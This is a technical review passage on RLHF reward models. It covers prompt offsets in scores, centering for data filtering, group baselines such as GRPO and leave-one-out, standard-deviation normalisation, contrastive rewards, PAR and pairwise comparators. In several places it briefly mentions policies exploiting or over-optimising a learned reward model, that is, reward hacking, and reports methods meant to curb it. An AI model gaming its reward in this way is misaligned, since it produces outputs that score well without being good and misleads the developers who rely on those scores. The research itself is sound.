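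The result is surprising for the three scorers trained on comparisons, because their offsets helped to select better responses even though their training data did not determine those offsets. Shared weights must have carried useful information from one prompt to another. The comparison loss does not guarantee that this will happen with other scorers or prompts.

Centering, which subtracts each prompt's average score, also made the selected responses worse in most other settings. On IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow instructions, it lowered the compliance rate of the selected responses by 6 to 11 percentage points. On summaries of news articles, it lowered the share of key facts covered for five of the six scorers, though only four of those losses were clear. Two commercial judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, selected HelpSteer responses about as well as the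 open scorers, and their selections were 0.10 and 0.22 points worse after centering. Subtracting only part of each prompt's average did not help either. When the researchers used half of the prompts to choose the best fraction to subtract, it was almost always zero.

HelpSteer is a favorable case for raw scores because people rated the responses to some prompts higher than the responses to others. In HelpSteer2, ratings differed little between prompts, so centering the scores, by subtracting the average score of a prompt's two responses, removed little useful information. Centering slightly raised the correlation with the ratings for five of seven scorers, but for every scorer, the responses selected with centered scores were rated no higher than those selected with raw scores. A developer should probably start with raw scores and center them only if doing so improves results on a rated sample.

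A scorer trained on labels that apply across prompts had no visible advantage in the HelpSteer test. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, built this scorer from users' feedback in real conversations. They mapped the feedback to four levels, from explicit rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4), and trained the scorer by ordinal regression, which uses the order of the levels without assuming that the steps between them are equal. Each label belongs to a single response, so training needs no rejected response. In the HelpSteer test, the responses it selected had a mean rating of 3.24, within the range of the other six scorers, and centering lowered that rating by 0.17 points. However, a satisfied user and a HelpSteer annotator may be judging different things.

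Fixed thresholds were less dependable than fixed fractions. A threshold that kept 30% of the responses on one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26% to 35% on the other half. On HelpSteer2, it kept 46% to 60% for five of the six scorers. The accepted responses still had mean ratings of about 3.2 to 3.4, so part of the increase was probably justified. But a developer who planned to keep 30% would have ended up with up to twice as much data as intended.

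### Training on the average rating

To find out whether training can improve the offset, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split an ordinary regression loss in two. Let r̄ and h̄ be the average score and the average rating of the n responses to one prompt, let e be the error on each response (its score minus its rating), and let ē = r̄ − h̄ be the average error. Then

(1/n) · Σ e² = (1/n) · Σ (e − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)².

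The first term on the right depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt, so a prompt offset does not affect it. The second term pulls the average score towards the average rating. The researchers trained scorers under three conditions: with both terms, with the average ratings shuffled among prompts, and without the second term. The conditions were otherwise identical, including the starting weights and data order. They trained Qwen3 language models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each, and repeated every condition with five random seeds. The table gives the results on 1,123 new prompts at 30% retention.

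| Target for the average score | Mean rating of selection, 1.7B | Accuracy on pairs, 1.7B | Mean rating of selection, 0.6B | Accuracy on pairs, 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct average rating | 3.345 | 75.3% | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| Shuffled average ratings | 3.234 | 74.7% | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| None | 3.226 | 76.1% | 3.202 | 74.2% |

At both sizes, the scorer without a target for the average was the most accurate of the three on pairs, but the scorer with the correct target selected better responses in every seed. Random selection would average 2.85 and perfect selection 3.81. The larger scorer achieved 52% of the gain possible over random selection with the correct target and 39% without a target.

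A further experiment used HelpSteer2 preference pairs and included a Bradley-Terry scorer. At 1.7 billion parameters, the scorer with correct average ratings was 1.3 percentage points more accurate on pairs than the Bradley-Terry scorer, which is within the margin of error, and their best-of-4 choices were about equally good. When selecting across prompts, however, the scorer with correct average ratings chose responses rated 0.18 points higher. The average ratings explain only part of that lead, because removing them from the regression lowered the result by just 0.06 points. The rest must come from other differences between training on ratings and training on preferences.

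These experiments have some weaknesses. The control conditions used settings tuned for or copied from the correct-target condition, which may have put them at a slight disadvantage, and all the trained scorers were small. It is also unclear whether better selection produces a better policy. The researchers trained one policy on preference data filtered by raw scores and another on data filtered by centered scores, and judges preferred neither. But each policy won only 50% to 51% of its comparisons with the starting model, so the training had little effect for a better filter to improve.

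### Why accuracy on pairs misses the problem

RewardBench, a widely used public benchmark for reward models, measures how often a scorer ranks the preferred response above the rejected response to the same prompt. Any offset leaves this number unchanged, so a scorer could reach 100% and still filter a data set badly, as in the example with prompts A and B. How much this matters depends on where the errors lie. For the six scorers on HelpSteer, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski worked out how good the selection could have been with each prompt's ranking left as it was and only the number of responses kept per prompt allowed to change. Better numbers would have added 0.36 to 0.48 points, and perfect rankings only another 0.04 to 0.06. (The first figure is somewhat inflated, since the calculation also takes advantage of noise in the ratings.)

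Accuracy on pairs also ignores prompts whose responses all have the same rating, because they yield no pair to rank. In the HelpSteer pool, 57 of the 378 prompts had four responses with the same rating. These prompts still matter to a filter, which should keep all four responses if they are excellent and drop all four if they are poor. Choosing a scorer by the quality of its selections rather than by its accuracy on pairs gained 0.04 points on new prompts, but the gain disappeared when the researchers left out those 57 prompts.

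A correlation over the whole data set mixes differences between prompts with differences within them, so it can overstate how well a scorer chooses among responses to the same prompt, as best-of-n requires. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a language-model judge on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. The judge's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 over all responses, but at only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the best of four by these scores achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved. The judge's scale was also coarse, and 67% of pairs were tied. In a best-of-2 test, having the judge compare the two responses directly raised its share of the possible improvement from 21% to 61%. Developers should therefore report the within-prompt correlation and the rate of ties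 when they use scores for best-of-n, and the quality of the selected set when they use them for filtering.

A reward model's accuracy can also be a poor guide to how well it will train a policy. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) called this problem "objective mismatch", a term from research on controlling robots and other systems with learned predictions, where predicting a system's next state more accurately does not always lead to better control. In RLHF, developers often assume that if a reward model agrees with held-out preferences, it will also produce a policy that does well in later tests. Reward models at the time typically agreed with at most 60% to 75% of held-out preferences. Lambert and Calandra argued from existing literature that a good reward model's scores correlate with the final evaluation, and that this may not be the model that produces the fastest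 rise in reward.

Razin and colleagues' compressed scorer was perfectly accurate, but its scores varied little among the responses that the policy was likely to produce for a prompt. This variance equals half the average squared gap in score between two such responses, whereas accuracy depends only on the sign of each gap. If a scorer gives three likely responses 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, it may rank them perfectly, but every advantage is close to zero and the policy barely changes. Multiplying all scores by 100 would help if the scorer compressed every gap equally, but not if its large gaps all involve responses that the policy almost never writes, because the developer will usually have set the scale based on those gaps.

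Razin and colleagues prove that in an extreme case a perfectly accurate scorer can be arbitrarily slow at improving a policy, while a scorer that gets almost every pair wrong can be fast, provided it gives one good response a much higher score than all others. The proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every response. Across six scorers in their experiments with real language models, the variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the training prompts, and accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28. The negative correlation is largely due to the inclusion of the compressed scorer, so it isn't evidence that inaccurate scorers are better. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. Some learned scorers improved the policy faster than the true reward did for the first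 couple of passes, because they spread the scores of its responses further apart.

A prompt offset does not affect the variance of scores within prompts, but it can make a low within-prompt variance hard to notice. In the filtering example, the variance of all six scores is 2.23, of which only 0.67 lies within prompts. A developer who looks at the spread of scores over a whole data set may therefore overestimate how much a policy can learn from those scores.

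The variance also changes with the policy, so no single ranking of scorers holds for all policies. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public scorers whose RewardBench results ranged from 65.4 to 90.9, and the scorer that raised true reward the most differed from model to model. The scorer with the lowest benchmark result had the highest variance for every starting model. Its own score rose the most during training, but true reward did not rise to match because the scorer was inaccurate. Before training, a developer can sample several responses per prompt from the policy, have people or a trusted judge label them, and measure the scorer's accuracy and within-prompt variance.

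## Training a policy on score differences

Prompt offsets matter when a developer filters a data set, because they affect which prompts are kept. A policy, however, has to answer every prompt it receives, so training can only shift probability between responses to the same prompt. An offset adds the same amount to the scores of all those responses, so in theory it doesn't affect the policy, whether or not the offset reflects real quality. This is the strongest reply to the concern that scores learned from comparisons will mislead a policy, and two short proofs support it.

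### Why the offset cancels

One proof concerns the policy that training aims for. For a single prompt, the average score minus the KL penalty is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · { r(y) − β · ln[π(y) / π₀(y)] },

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. The formula stated earlier for the best policy is π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Solving it for r(y) and substituting the result gives

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · Σ π(y) · ln[π(y) / π*(y)].

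The last sum is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy. Each policy's probabilities sum to 1, so adding an offset C to every score raises J(π) by C for every policy and doesn't change which policy is best.

In the earlier two-prompt example, one scorer gives prompt B's two responses 0.5 and −0.5, and the other gives them 3.5 and 2.5. If the starting model is equally likely to produce either response and β = 1, the best policy produces the better response 73% of the time under either scorer.

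The other proof concerns the steps that training takes. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises the average score fastest. For one prompt it is

Σ π(y) · r(y) · ∇ln π(y) = Σ r(y) · ∇π(y),

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the parameters. An offset adds C · Σ ∇π(y) to this. The sum of the gradients is the gradient of the sum, and the sum of the probabilities is always 1, so the added term is C · ∇1 = 0. The KL penalty doesn't involve the score at all. The same argument shows why a developer can subtract any baseline that depends only on the prompt.

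### How the offset gets back in

The second proof is about an average over all the responses the policy could produce, but a real update uses only a few samples. Suppose the policy can give only the two responses to prompt B, a single parameter controls the odds between them, and both are equally likely. The gradient of ln π is +0.5 for the better response and −0.5 for the worse one. With scores of 0.5 and −0.5, either sample contributes +0.25, which moves the policy towards the better response. With scores of 3.5 and 2.5, sampling the better response contributes +1.75 and sampling the worse one contributes −1.25. The average is still +0.25, but each update now pushes the policy strongly towards the sampled response. The standard deviation is 1.5, so it would take 36 samples to reduce the standard error to 0.25, the size of the average itself.

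Real policies have countless possible responses, which makes the sampling problem worse. If the policy samples both responses to prompt B and the baseline is 0, the update reinforces both and takes probability from unsampled responses, some of which may be better than either. If the offset were −10 instead, both samples would lose probability, and unsampled responses, including nonsense, would gain it.

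The table shows the advantages under several baselines when the policy samples two responses to each prompt and the scorer has shifted the scores for prompt B upwards.

| Response | Score | Baseline 0 | Mean of all four scores | Mean of the prompt's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, better | 2 | +2 | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| Prompt A, worse | 1 | +1 | −1.25 | −0.5 |
| Prompt B, better | 3.5 | +3.5 | +1.25 | +0.5 |
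| Prompt B, worse | 2.5 | +2.5 | +0.25 | −0.5 |

Subtracting the mean of all four scores discourages both responses to prompt A and encourages both responses to prompt B. Only subtracting each prompt's own mean encourages the better response and discourages the worse one on both prompts.

PPO uses its value function as a baseline for each prompt. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the standard setup, in which the policy incurs a KL penalty at every token (a word or part of a word) and receives the scorer's number only at the last one. To spread this late reward over the response, PPO sums the errors in the value function's step-by-step predictions from each token onwards, multiplying each error by γλ for every token of distance. With the common settings γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95, this factor is 0.949.

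Suppose the scores on a prompt include an offset of 3 that the value function does not predict. The offset then appears only in the final prediction error. It adds 3 to the advantage of the last token, about 1.5 to that of the token 13 places earlier, and less than 0.02 to that of a token 100 places earlier. The policy would therefore learn mainly to repeat the endings of its responses to that prompt, whether or not those endings were good. The offset no longer affects any prediction error once the value function has learned to predict it.

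How fast the value function learns the offsets depends on the data. A training run may use each prompt only once or a few times, so the value function cannot memorize the offsets and has to infer them from features of the prompt. It often can, because a scorer's offsets come from such features. Many developers also initialize the value function from the reward model, which may give it part of the offset from the start. But the reward model learned to score complete responses, so its output halfway through a response does not reliably predict the final score.

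Clipping scores can erase differences between responses that more samples won't restore. If a developer caps all scores at 2.5, the two responses to the shifted prompt B both score 2.5, and the policy can no longer learn which one is better. The cap has no effect on prompt A, or on prompt B under the other scorer. PPO's own clipping limits changes in the policy's probabilities instead of scores, but it depends on the sign of the advantage. With a typical limit of 0.2, PPO stops raising the probability of a response with a positive advantage once it has risen by 20%, and stops lowering the probability of one with a negative advantage once it has fallen by 20%. An offset that flips the sign therefore reverses the direction in which the response's probability can move. PPO's clipping also undermines the proof about the gradient, which requires every sample to count.

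Many implementations also divide by a standard deviation calculated over the whole batch. Differences between prompts increase this standard deviation, so dividing by it shrinks the differences within prompts, but probably not by much. For the public scorers that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested on HelpSteer, about half of the variance was between prompts, and removing it would reduce the standard deviation by 29%. The between-prompt share may be higher during training, because a policy's own samples are usually more alike than the HelpSteer responses, which came from several models.

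### Building the cancellation into the algorithm

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) developed a theorem and an algorithm from these observations in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*. They call two scorers equivalent if their scores differ only by a function of the prompt, and they call an algorithm invariant if equivalent scorers lead to identical policy updates on the same prompts and responses. They prove that PPO, then the standard choice for RLHF, is not invariant if the value function starts from the same initial state under both scorers. The proof uses the calculation above. With the value function held fixed, the offset enters the advantages, and a large enough offset can change them to any number.

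The condition about the initial state matters because, if a developer initializes the value function from the scorer, equivalent scorers produce different initial value functions, and part of the offset may cancel from the first step. The theorem does not establish how large the effect is in practice, and it does not cover a value function that has had time to learn.

Their algorithm, P3O, avoids the value function by sampling two responses to each prompt. The derivation starts from the ordinary policy gradient and uses the policy's average score as the baseline. Writing that average as a sum over a second response, y₂, gives

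Σ [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] · π(y₂) · ∇π(y₁),

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses. Exchanging the labels y₁ and y₂ gives an equally valid expression, and the mean of the two is

½ · E{ [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] · ∇ln[π(y₁) / π(y₂)] },

where E denotes the average over two independent samples from the policy. The scores appear only as a difference, so the offset cancels in every single update, not just on average. For prompt B, the difference is 1 under both scorers, and the update raises the odds of the better response over the worse one by the same amount.

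P3O then adds clipping, as in PPO, in one of two forms. Separate clipping limits the change in each response's probability, and joint clipping limits the change in the ratio of the two probabilities. On Reddit summaries, separate clipping reached slightly higher scores, but joint clipping gave a better trade-off between score and distance from the starting model, so the researchers used it for the final comparisons.

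They tested these on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogue data, with GPT-4 as the judge. P3O's responses beat PPO's 57.0% of the time and the starting model's 69.3% of the time. PPO had some advantages in this comparison, because the researchers tuned the learning rate for PPO and reused it for P3O, and they doubled PPO's batch size so that both algorithms saw the same number of responses. They also tried an online form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one, and used the scorer to label fresh pairs. Online DPO is also invariant. It reached higher scores than P3O but moved further from the starting model, and GPT-4 preferred its responses to P3O's only 45.4% of the time.

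These results don't show how much of P3O's lead comes from removing the offset. P3O also treats a whole response as one action, where PPO assigns credit token by token, and it has no value function, which could introduce errors unrelated to the offset. A more direct test would be to train each method twice from the same random seed, once on the original scores and once with a random number added to all scores on each prompt. With P3O the two runs should match up to rounding error, and with PPO the difference would measure how much the offset matters.

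### Group baselines

The same cancellation now comes as standard in algorithms that sample a group of responses to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score. The leave-one-out method subtracts the mean score of the other responses in the group, so each response's baseline is independent of its own score. For a group of G responses the two differ only by a constant factor:

r(yᵢ) − (mean of the others) = G / (G − 1) · [r(yᵢ) − (mean of all)].

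In the earlier example of four summaries, the leave-one-out advantages are +1.33, 0, 0 and −1.33 instead of +1, 0, 0 and −1. A developer can offset this factor of 4/3 by adjusting the learning rate. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) notes that leave-one-out advantages give an unbiased estimate of the gradient, with less variance than raw rewards give. With two responses and no clipping, this estimate is the same as the pairwise gradient of Wu and colleagues. Another method, ReMax, subtracts the score of the response the policy produces by always picking the most probable next token.

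All of these methods remove the offset exactly, whatever its size, but they also discard any sign that the whole group is bad. If the policy writes four terrible summaries, the least terrible one still gets a positive advantage. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) objects that such a policy learns to beat its own samples on the same prompt instead of to be good in general. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a perfect value function would also subtract the policy's average score on that prompt and so reinforce the least terrible summary. Making that summary more likely is also an improvement, as long as the scorer ranks it correctly.

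Their experiments are more interesting than the objection because one method leaves the offset in. That method samples one response per prompt, subtracts the batch's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. They trained a Bradley-Terry scorer on about 700,000 preference pairs and used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 prompts. The table shows results on Chat-Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

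| Method | Responses per prompt | What it subtracts | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 1 | Mean of the whole batch | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 4 | Mean of the group | 46.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 4 | Mean of the other three | 44.6 |
| ReMax | 1, plus 1 for the baseline | Score of the most-probable-token response | 45.1 |

The method that ignores the offset problem tied with GRPO and beat the other two methods that solve it. GRPO's reward rose along with a rapid increase in KL divergence, which the researchers suspect is a sign that the policy was exploiting the reward model. The differences between methods are small and may not mean much, but this table is hard to reconcile with the view that prompt offsets routinely ruin policy training. One likely reason they don't is that noise from different prompts partly averages out in a large batch. Another is that real offsets are moderate.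 If half of the variance lies between prompts, the offsets are about as large as the differences between responses, whereas the shift in the two-prompt example was six times the standard deviation within a prompt. Sampling one response per prompt also lets a developer cover more prompts with the same computation.

Developers who have the compute to sample several responses per prompt should still subtract the group mean, since it requires nothing extra and protects against a scorer with unusually large offsets.

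### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out that subtracting the group's mean leaves the goal of training unchanged, but dividing by the group's standard deviation, the usual next step in GRPO, changes it.

A reasonable argument for dividing by the standard deviation is that the scale of the scores differs between easily judged and difficult prompts, and dividing could even it out. If every score on a prompt is the true quality multiplied by some factor, plus an offset, subtracting the mean removes the offset and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor. Division also helps with the slow learning that Razin and colleagues found when a scorer's outputs vary little, because it scales the advantages on every prompt to the same size.

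Some groups contain four equally good responses, but dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies even tiny differences in their scores. Four summaries with scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1 get advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. So do four summaries with scores of 2.003, 2.002, 2.002 and 2.001, although the differences between them are probably meaningless. In a group of two, the advantages are always +1 and −1 unless the scores are tied. Division then keeps only the sign of the score difference, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes.

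As the standard deviation of a group's scores approaches zero, the advantages stay bounded because the differences from the mean shrink at the same rate. In a group of four, no advantage can exceed 1.73. Hu and colleagues' warning that the advantage "explodes" is therefore not quite right. However, the factor by which division magnifies a given difference in score, and any error in that difference, does grow without limit.

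Division also interacts with the KL penalty, which GRPO usually applies as a separate term. Dividing the advantages by 0.01 without changing the penalty shifts the balance between them as much as dividing β by 100. The policy is therefore least constrained to stay near the starting model on the prompts where the responses' scores differ least.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes the problem with a simple model in which each score is the response's true value plus random noise. The true values within a group have variance Var(f), and the noise has variance τ². After the scores are divided by their standard deviation, the total variance is 1 on every prompt, and noise accounts for τ² / [Var(f) + τ²] of it. If τ = 0.1, noise accounts for about 1% of the variance when the true values have a standard deviation of 1, and half when they have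 a standard deviation of 0.1. When the responses are equally good, all of the variance is noise, but the update is just as large.

The researchers tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with GRPO on a Bradley-Terry style reward, with and without division. Removing the division raised the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for longer answers, from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general requests. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, though the uncertainty intervals overlap slightly. GPT-4o was the judge for both benchmarks. The responses also became a little more varied. On math problems, where a program marks each answer right or wrong without noise, division made little difference.

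Even with such right-or-wrong rewards, division changes how much each prompt counts. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* shows that if the policy solves a problem with probability ρ, the size of the leave-one-out update is proportional to ρ(1 − ρ), while the size of GRPO's update is proportional to √(ρ(1 − ρ)). Division therefore doubles the update on a problem the policy solves half the time and multiplies it by about ten on one it solves 1% of the time.

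The same effect occurs in image generation, because a model's images for one prompt often look alike and get nearly equal scores. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls the result an "illusory advantage," in which dividing by the standard deviation magnifies tiny gaps and the policy over-optimizes them. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) proves that the standardized advantage is a biased estimate of the true one and can greatly overstate it. It suggests leaving out prompts whose rewards vary little, using a reward model that discriminates better, or changing the standard deviation term.

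The worst case doesn't always happen. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of language models that recommend items, the reward was the share of people who had named the recommended item. If one recommendation in a group matches the choice of one person out of 40 and the rest match nobody's, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives it the same advantage as if all 40 people had named it. One run with this setup broke down, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. But a different model with a control on output length trained normally, and dividing by the group's standard deviation gave better results than dividing by the batch's.

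A compromise is to subtract the group's mean and divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This removes the offset but keeps small gaps small. Hu and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model that solves math problems by writing code. Its average accuracy was 24.1%, compared with 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO, but they also changed how the KL penalty was computed, and the reward came from checking answers rather than from a learned scorer. With a learned scorer, the noise argument and the Llama result are both reasons to keep the sizes of the gaps, so dividing by the batch's standard deviation, or not dividing at all, seems the better default.

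### Subtracting a reference score

Before group baselines became common, developers looked for other ways to give the score a useful zero point. In its 2020 summary work and its 2022 InstructGPT work, OpenAI subtracted a single constant from all scores, so the value function did not have to learn an offset shared by all prompts. Subtracting a constant leaves the differences between prompts in place, as does subtracting the mean of all four scores in the table of advantages above.

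Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, subtracted a different number from the reward for each prompt. Before training, they sampled up to five responses to each prompt from the starting model and scored them. During PPO, they subtracted the mean of these scores from the score of each new response to that prompt. The reference responses affect only the reward and are not part of the policy's input.

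They offer several explanations for why this should help. For rewards of 0 or 1, they prove that the average contrastive reward on a prompt shrinks as the scorer becomes less reliable there, and conclude that such prompts influence training less. But the policy learns from differences between the rewards of its responses to a prompt, and subtracting the same number from each reward doesn't change those differences. By the two proofs above, it changes neither the best policy nor the expected gradient. Any gain must come from optimization, through less noisy updates, a value function with less to learn, or a different effective step size. Of their explanations, only variance reduction is consistent with this.

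Results with different numbers of reference responses give some support to this explanation. A single reference score is a poor estimate of the prompt's average, so subtracting it removes the offset only roughly. On helpfulness prompts, the win rate over ordinary PPO exceeded the loss rate by 2.9 percentage points with one reference response, 14.7 with three and 18.5 with five. On harmlessness prompts the pattern was less regular, with leads of 15.7, 11.7 and 17.7 points.

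For these figures, GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders, and three people voted on the pairs where it was inconsistent or declared a tie. With five references, the contrastive policy won 32.4% of the harmlessness comparisons and lost 14.7%. On a separate set of safety prompts it won 36.7% and lost 30.6%. The paper gives two results for helpfulness, 58.0% to 35.0% in one place and 48.0% to 29.5% in another, and its percentages for summaries add up to 103. The helpfulness, harmlessness and summary comparisons used only about 100 prompts each. On the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, the policy's win rate over PPO was 54.4% with one reward model as the judge and 77.2% with another.

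The researchers also rescaled the contrastive rewards, which changes the step size. They found that dividing rewards by their running standard deviation slowed learning, so they instead multiplied the contrastive reward by the ratio of the running mean of the raw scores to the running mean of the contrastive rewards. Adding 10 to every raw score would leave the contrastive rewards unchanged but increase this ratio. The arbitrary zero point that the subtraction removed therefore still affects the step size, and some of the gain over PPO may come from the change in step size.

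Contrastive rewards have no effect in a group-based algorithm, because subtracting the group mean cancels the number the developer already subtracted from each score. They could still help a developer who uses PPO with one response per prompt.

### A sigmoid changes the goal

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, take the difference from a reference score and pass it through the logistic function, also called the sigmoid:

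reward = σ(r(y) − r(reference response)).

Preference As Reward (PAR) trains the policy on the sigmoid of the difference between the reward model's scores for the new response and a reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the probability that the new response beats the reference, which is how the method got its name. With several references, PAR averages the probabilities.

Unlike subtraction alone, PAR changes the policy's objective. The reward rises by 0.381 when the policy's lead over the reference grows from 0 to 2 points, but by only 0.016 when it grows from 4 to 6. The policy therefore gains little from pushing its scores very high, where the scorer is most likely to be wrong. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the predicted probability of beating the reference matched an outside judge's verdicts fairly well up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.39 points,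 and became less reliable beyond that.

The sigmoid needs the reference because, applied to raw scores, it would make the size of the reward differences depend on the prompt offset. For the two responses to prompt B, the reward difference is 0.245 when the scores are 0.5 and −0.5 but only 0.047 when they are 3.5 and 2.5. In experiments, a sigmoid without a reference performed much worse than PAR with a single reference response. Going from one reference to ten hardly changed PAR's results.

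PAR resembles the transformation of Wang and colleagues, which uses the logarithm of the same probability. The two nearly agree when a response scores far above the reference, but differ when it scores far below. Improving from 6 points below the reference to 4 points below raises the reward by 1.98 under the logarithm but by only 0.016 under PAR. PAR therefore gives the policy little guidance on prompts where its responses score far below the reference. This should seldom matter at the start of training, since the policy begins as a copy of the model that wrote the reference responses.

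The researchers first trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with PPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, using different versions of the reward. The table shows each policy's length-controlled win rate against its starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0 after one pass through the data, as judged by the language model DeepSeek-V3.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score minus running mean, divided by running standard deviation | 0.03% |
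| Score limited to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Logarithm of the probability of beating a reference | 47.6% |
| Probability of beating a reference (PAR) | 70.8% |

PAR did best, but the simple rescaling came close without using any reference response. Rescaling leaves the prompt offsets in and mostly makes the rewards smaller, which is similar to strengthening the KL penalty. Raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 also lowered the learned score and improved the win rate. Much of PAR's advantage over raw scores in this test therefore probably comes from keeping rewards small relative to the penalty, rather than from handling the offset. The raw-score policy is also a very weak baseline, because it had collapsed completely.

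A second set of experiments, using Anthropic's helpfulness data, compared PAR only with raw scores, but on four base models and with several algorithms. Under PPO, win rates declined or collapsed with raw scores for both sizes of Gemma 2 and for Llama 3.1, while training with PAR stayed stable. On Qwen3-4B, neither reward led to a collapse, and PAR brought no clear benefit.

Under GRPO, which has no value function, the gains were smaller. For Llama 3.1, the win rate with raw scores fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 as training continued, while PAR's ended near 0.62. For the smaller Gemma 2 model both rewards were stable, and for Qwen3-4B raw scores finished slightly ahead, at 0.84 against 0.81. Fu and colleagues take this as support for their view that PAR works largely by making the value function easier to train. (They also prove an upper bound on the variance of the rewards that the value function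 has to predict. With their setting of γ = 0.999, the bound is one million, so it cannot explain the improvement.)

Two of the researchers checked the automated judge used in the second set of experiments by comparing 200 pairs of responses from the PAR run on the smaller Gemma 2 model. One preferred the policy's response to the starting model's in 70.0% of pairs and the other in 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%. The two researchers agreed on 78% of the pairs.

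PAR had only a limited effect on a policy's peak win rate during training. Its main benefit was keeping the win rate high for longer, which gave the developer more time to stop training. A team that already evaluates its policy often and keeps the best version gains less from PAR, especially if it uses a group baseline. For a team that trains with PPO and rarely checks its policy, using one reference response per prompt is a safeguard that adds little compute.

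## Using a model that compares two responses as the reward

Reference scores, sigmoids and group means all make a scorer's output more like the result of a comparison. A developer can instead use a comparator, a model that compares two responses both in training and in use. Its output contains no prompt offset, but each reward requires a second response.

### Pairwise-RL

*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes Pairwise-RL, a full training pipeline built at ByteDance around a comparator. The comparator is a language model that reads a question and two responses and answers yes or no when asked whether one response is better than the other. The team trained it on 261,760 comparisons made by people. Language models often favor a response because of its position, so the team put both orders of each pair in the same training batch. A small extra term in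 the loss penalized the model when its judgments for the two orders disagreed.

During policy training, the comparator reads the policy's new response y and a reference response y* in both orders. The reward is

r(y) = ½ · [P(yes, y is better than y*) + P(no, y* is not better than y)].

Suppose the comparator gives a probability of 0.8 when asked whether y is better, and 0.4 when asked whether y* is better. The second answer implies a probability of 0.6 that y is better, so the reward is ½ · (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.7. If the two responses are identical, both questions are the same and the reward is 0.5, however biased the comparator is towards one position or the word "yes".

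The team compared this model with an ordinary scorer on held-out human preferences. The table shows the share of pairs that each ordered correctly.

| Test data | Comparator, one order | Comparator, other order | Comparator, both orders | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the training data | 68.3% | 68.4% | 69.5% | 65.8% |
| Different prompts and annotation rules | 74.4% | 70.5% | 74.4% | 70.9% |

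The comparator led by about 3.6 percentage points on both sets, and the two models were about equal on RewardBench. Some of the lead comes from reading each pair twice. On the second set, the comparator was slightly less accurate than the scorer when it read the two responses in the worse order. The models also differ in their output as well as their input. The comparator answers in words, as its underlying language model was trained to do, while the scorer has a new output layer.

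Xu and colleagues then used PPO to train a 70-billion-parameter policy twice, once with ordinary scores as the reward and once with the comparator's win probabilities. On ByteDance's internal tests, the overall score was 52.3 with the comparator and 50.9 without it. The largest gains were in language tasks (48.2 against 45.2), long texts (73.1 against 70.6) and reasoning (51.1 against 48.7). On eight public benchmarks, the policy trained with the comparator did better on six and worse on two, with an average gain of about 1 point. These differences are small, the paper gives no uncertainty intervals, and outsiders cannot repeat the internal tests.

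The experiment also doesn't show that the comparator caused the gain. Standard PPO used raw scores, whereas Pairwise-RL used a reward between 0 and 1, measured against a reference response. Preference As Reward makes the same two changes with an ordinary scorer, and those changes alone kept several policies from collapsing. A third run would have separated their effect from the comparator's if it had used an ordinary scorer, subtracted the score of the same reference response, and passed the difference through a sigmoid.

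### Should the value function see the reference?

PPO's value function predicts future reward, and in Pairwise-RL that reward depends on a reference response that the policy is not given. Xu and colleagues argue that without the reference, the value function cannot accurately predict the chance of beating it. But if the value function is given the reference, they argue, it evaluates a different situation from the one in which the policy acts, which biases its predictions and can push the policy away from the best direction.

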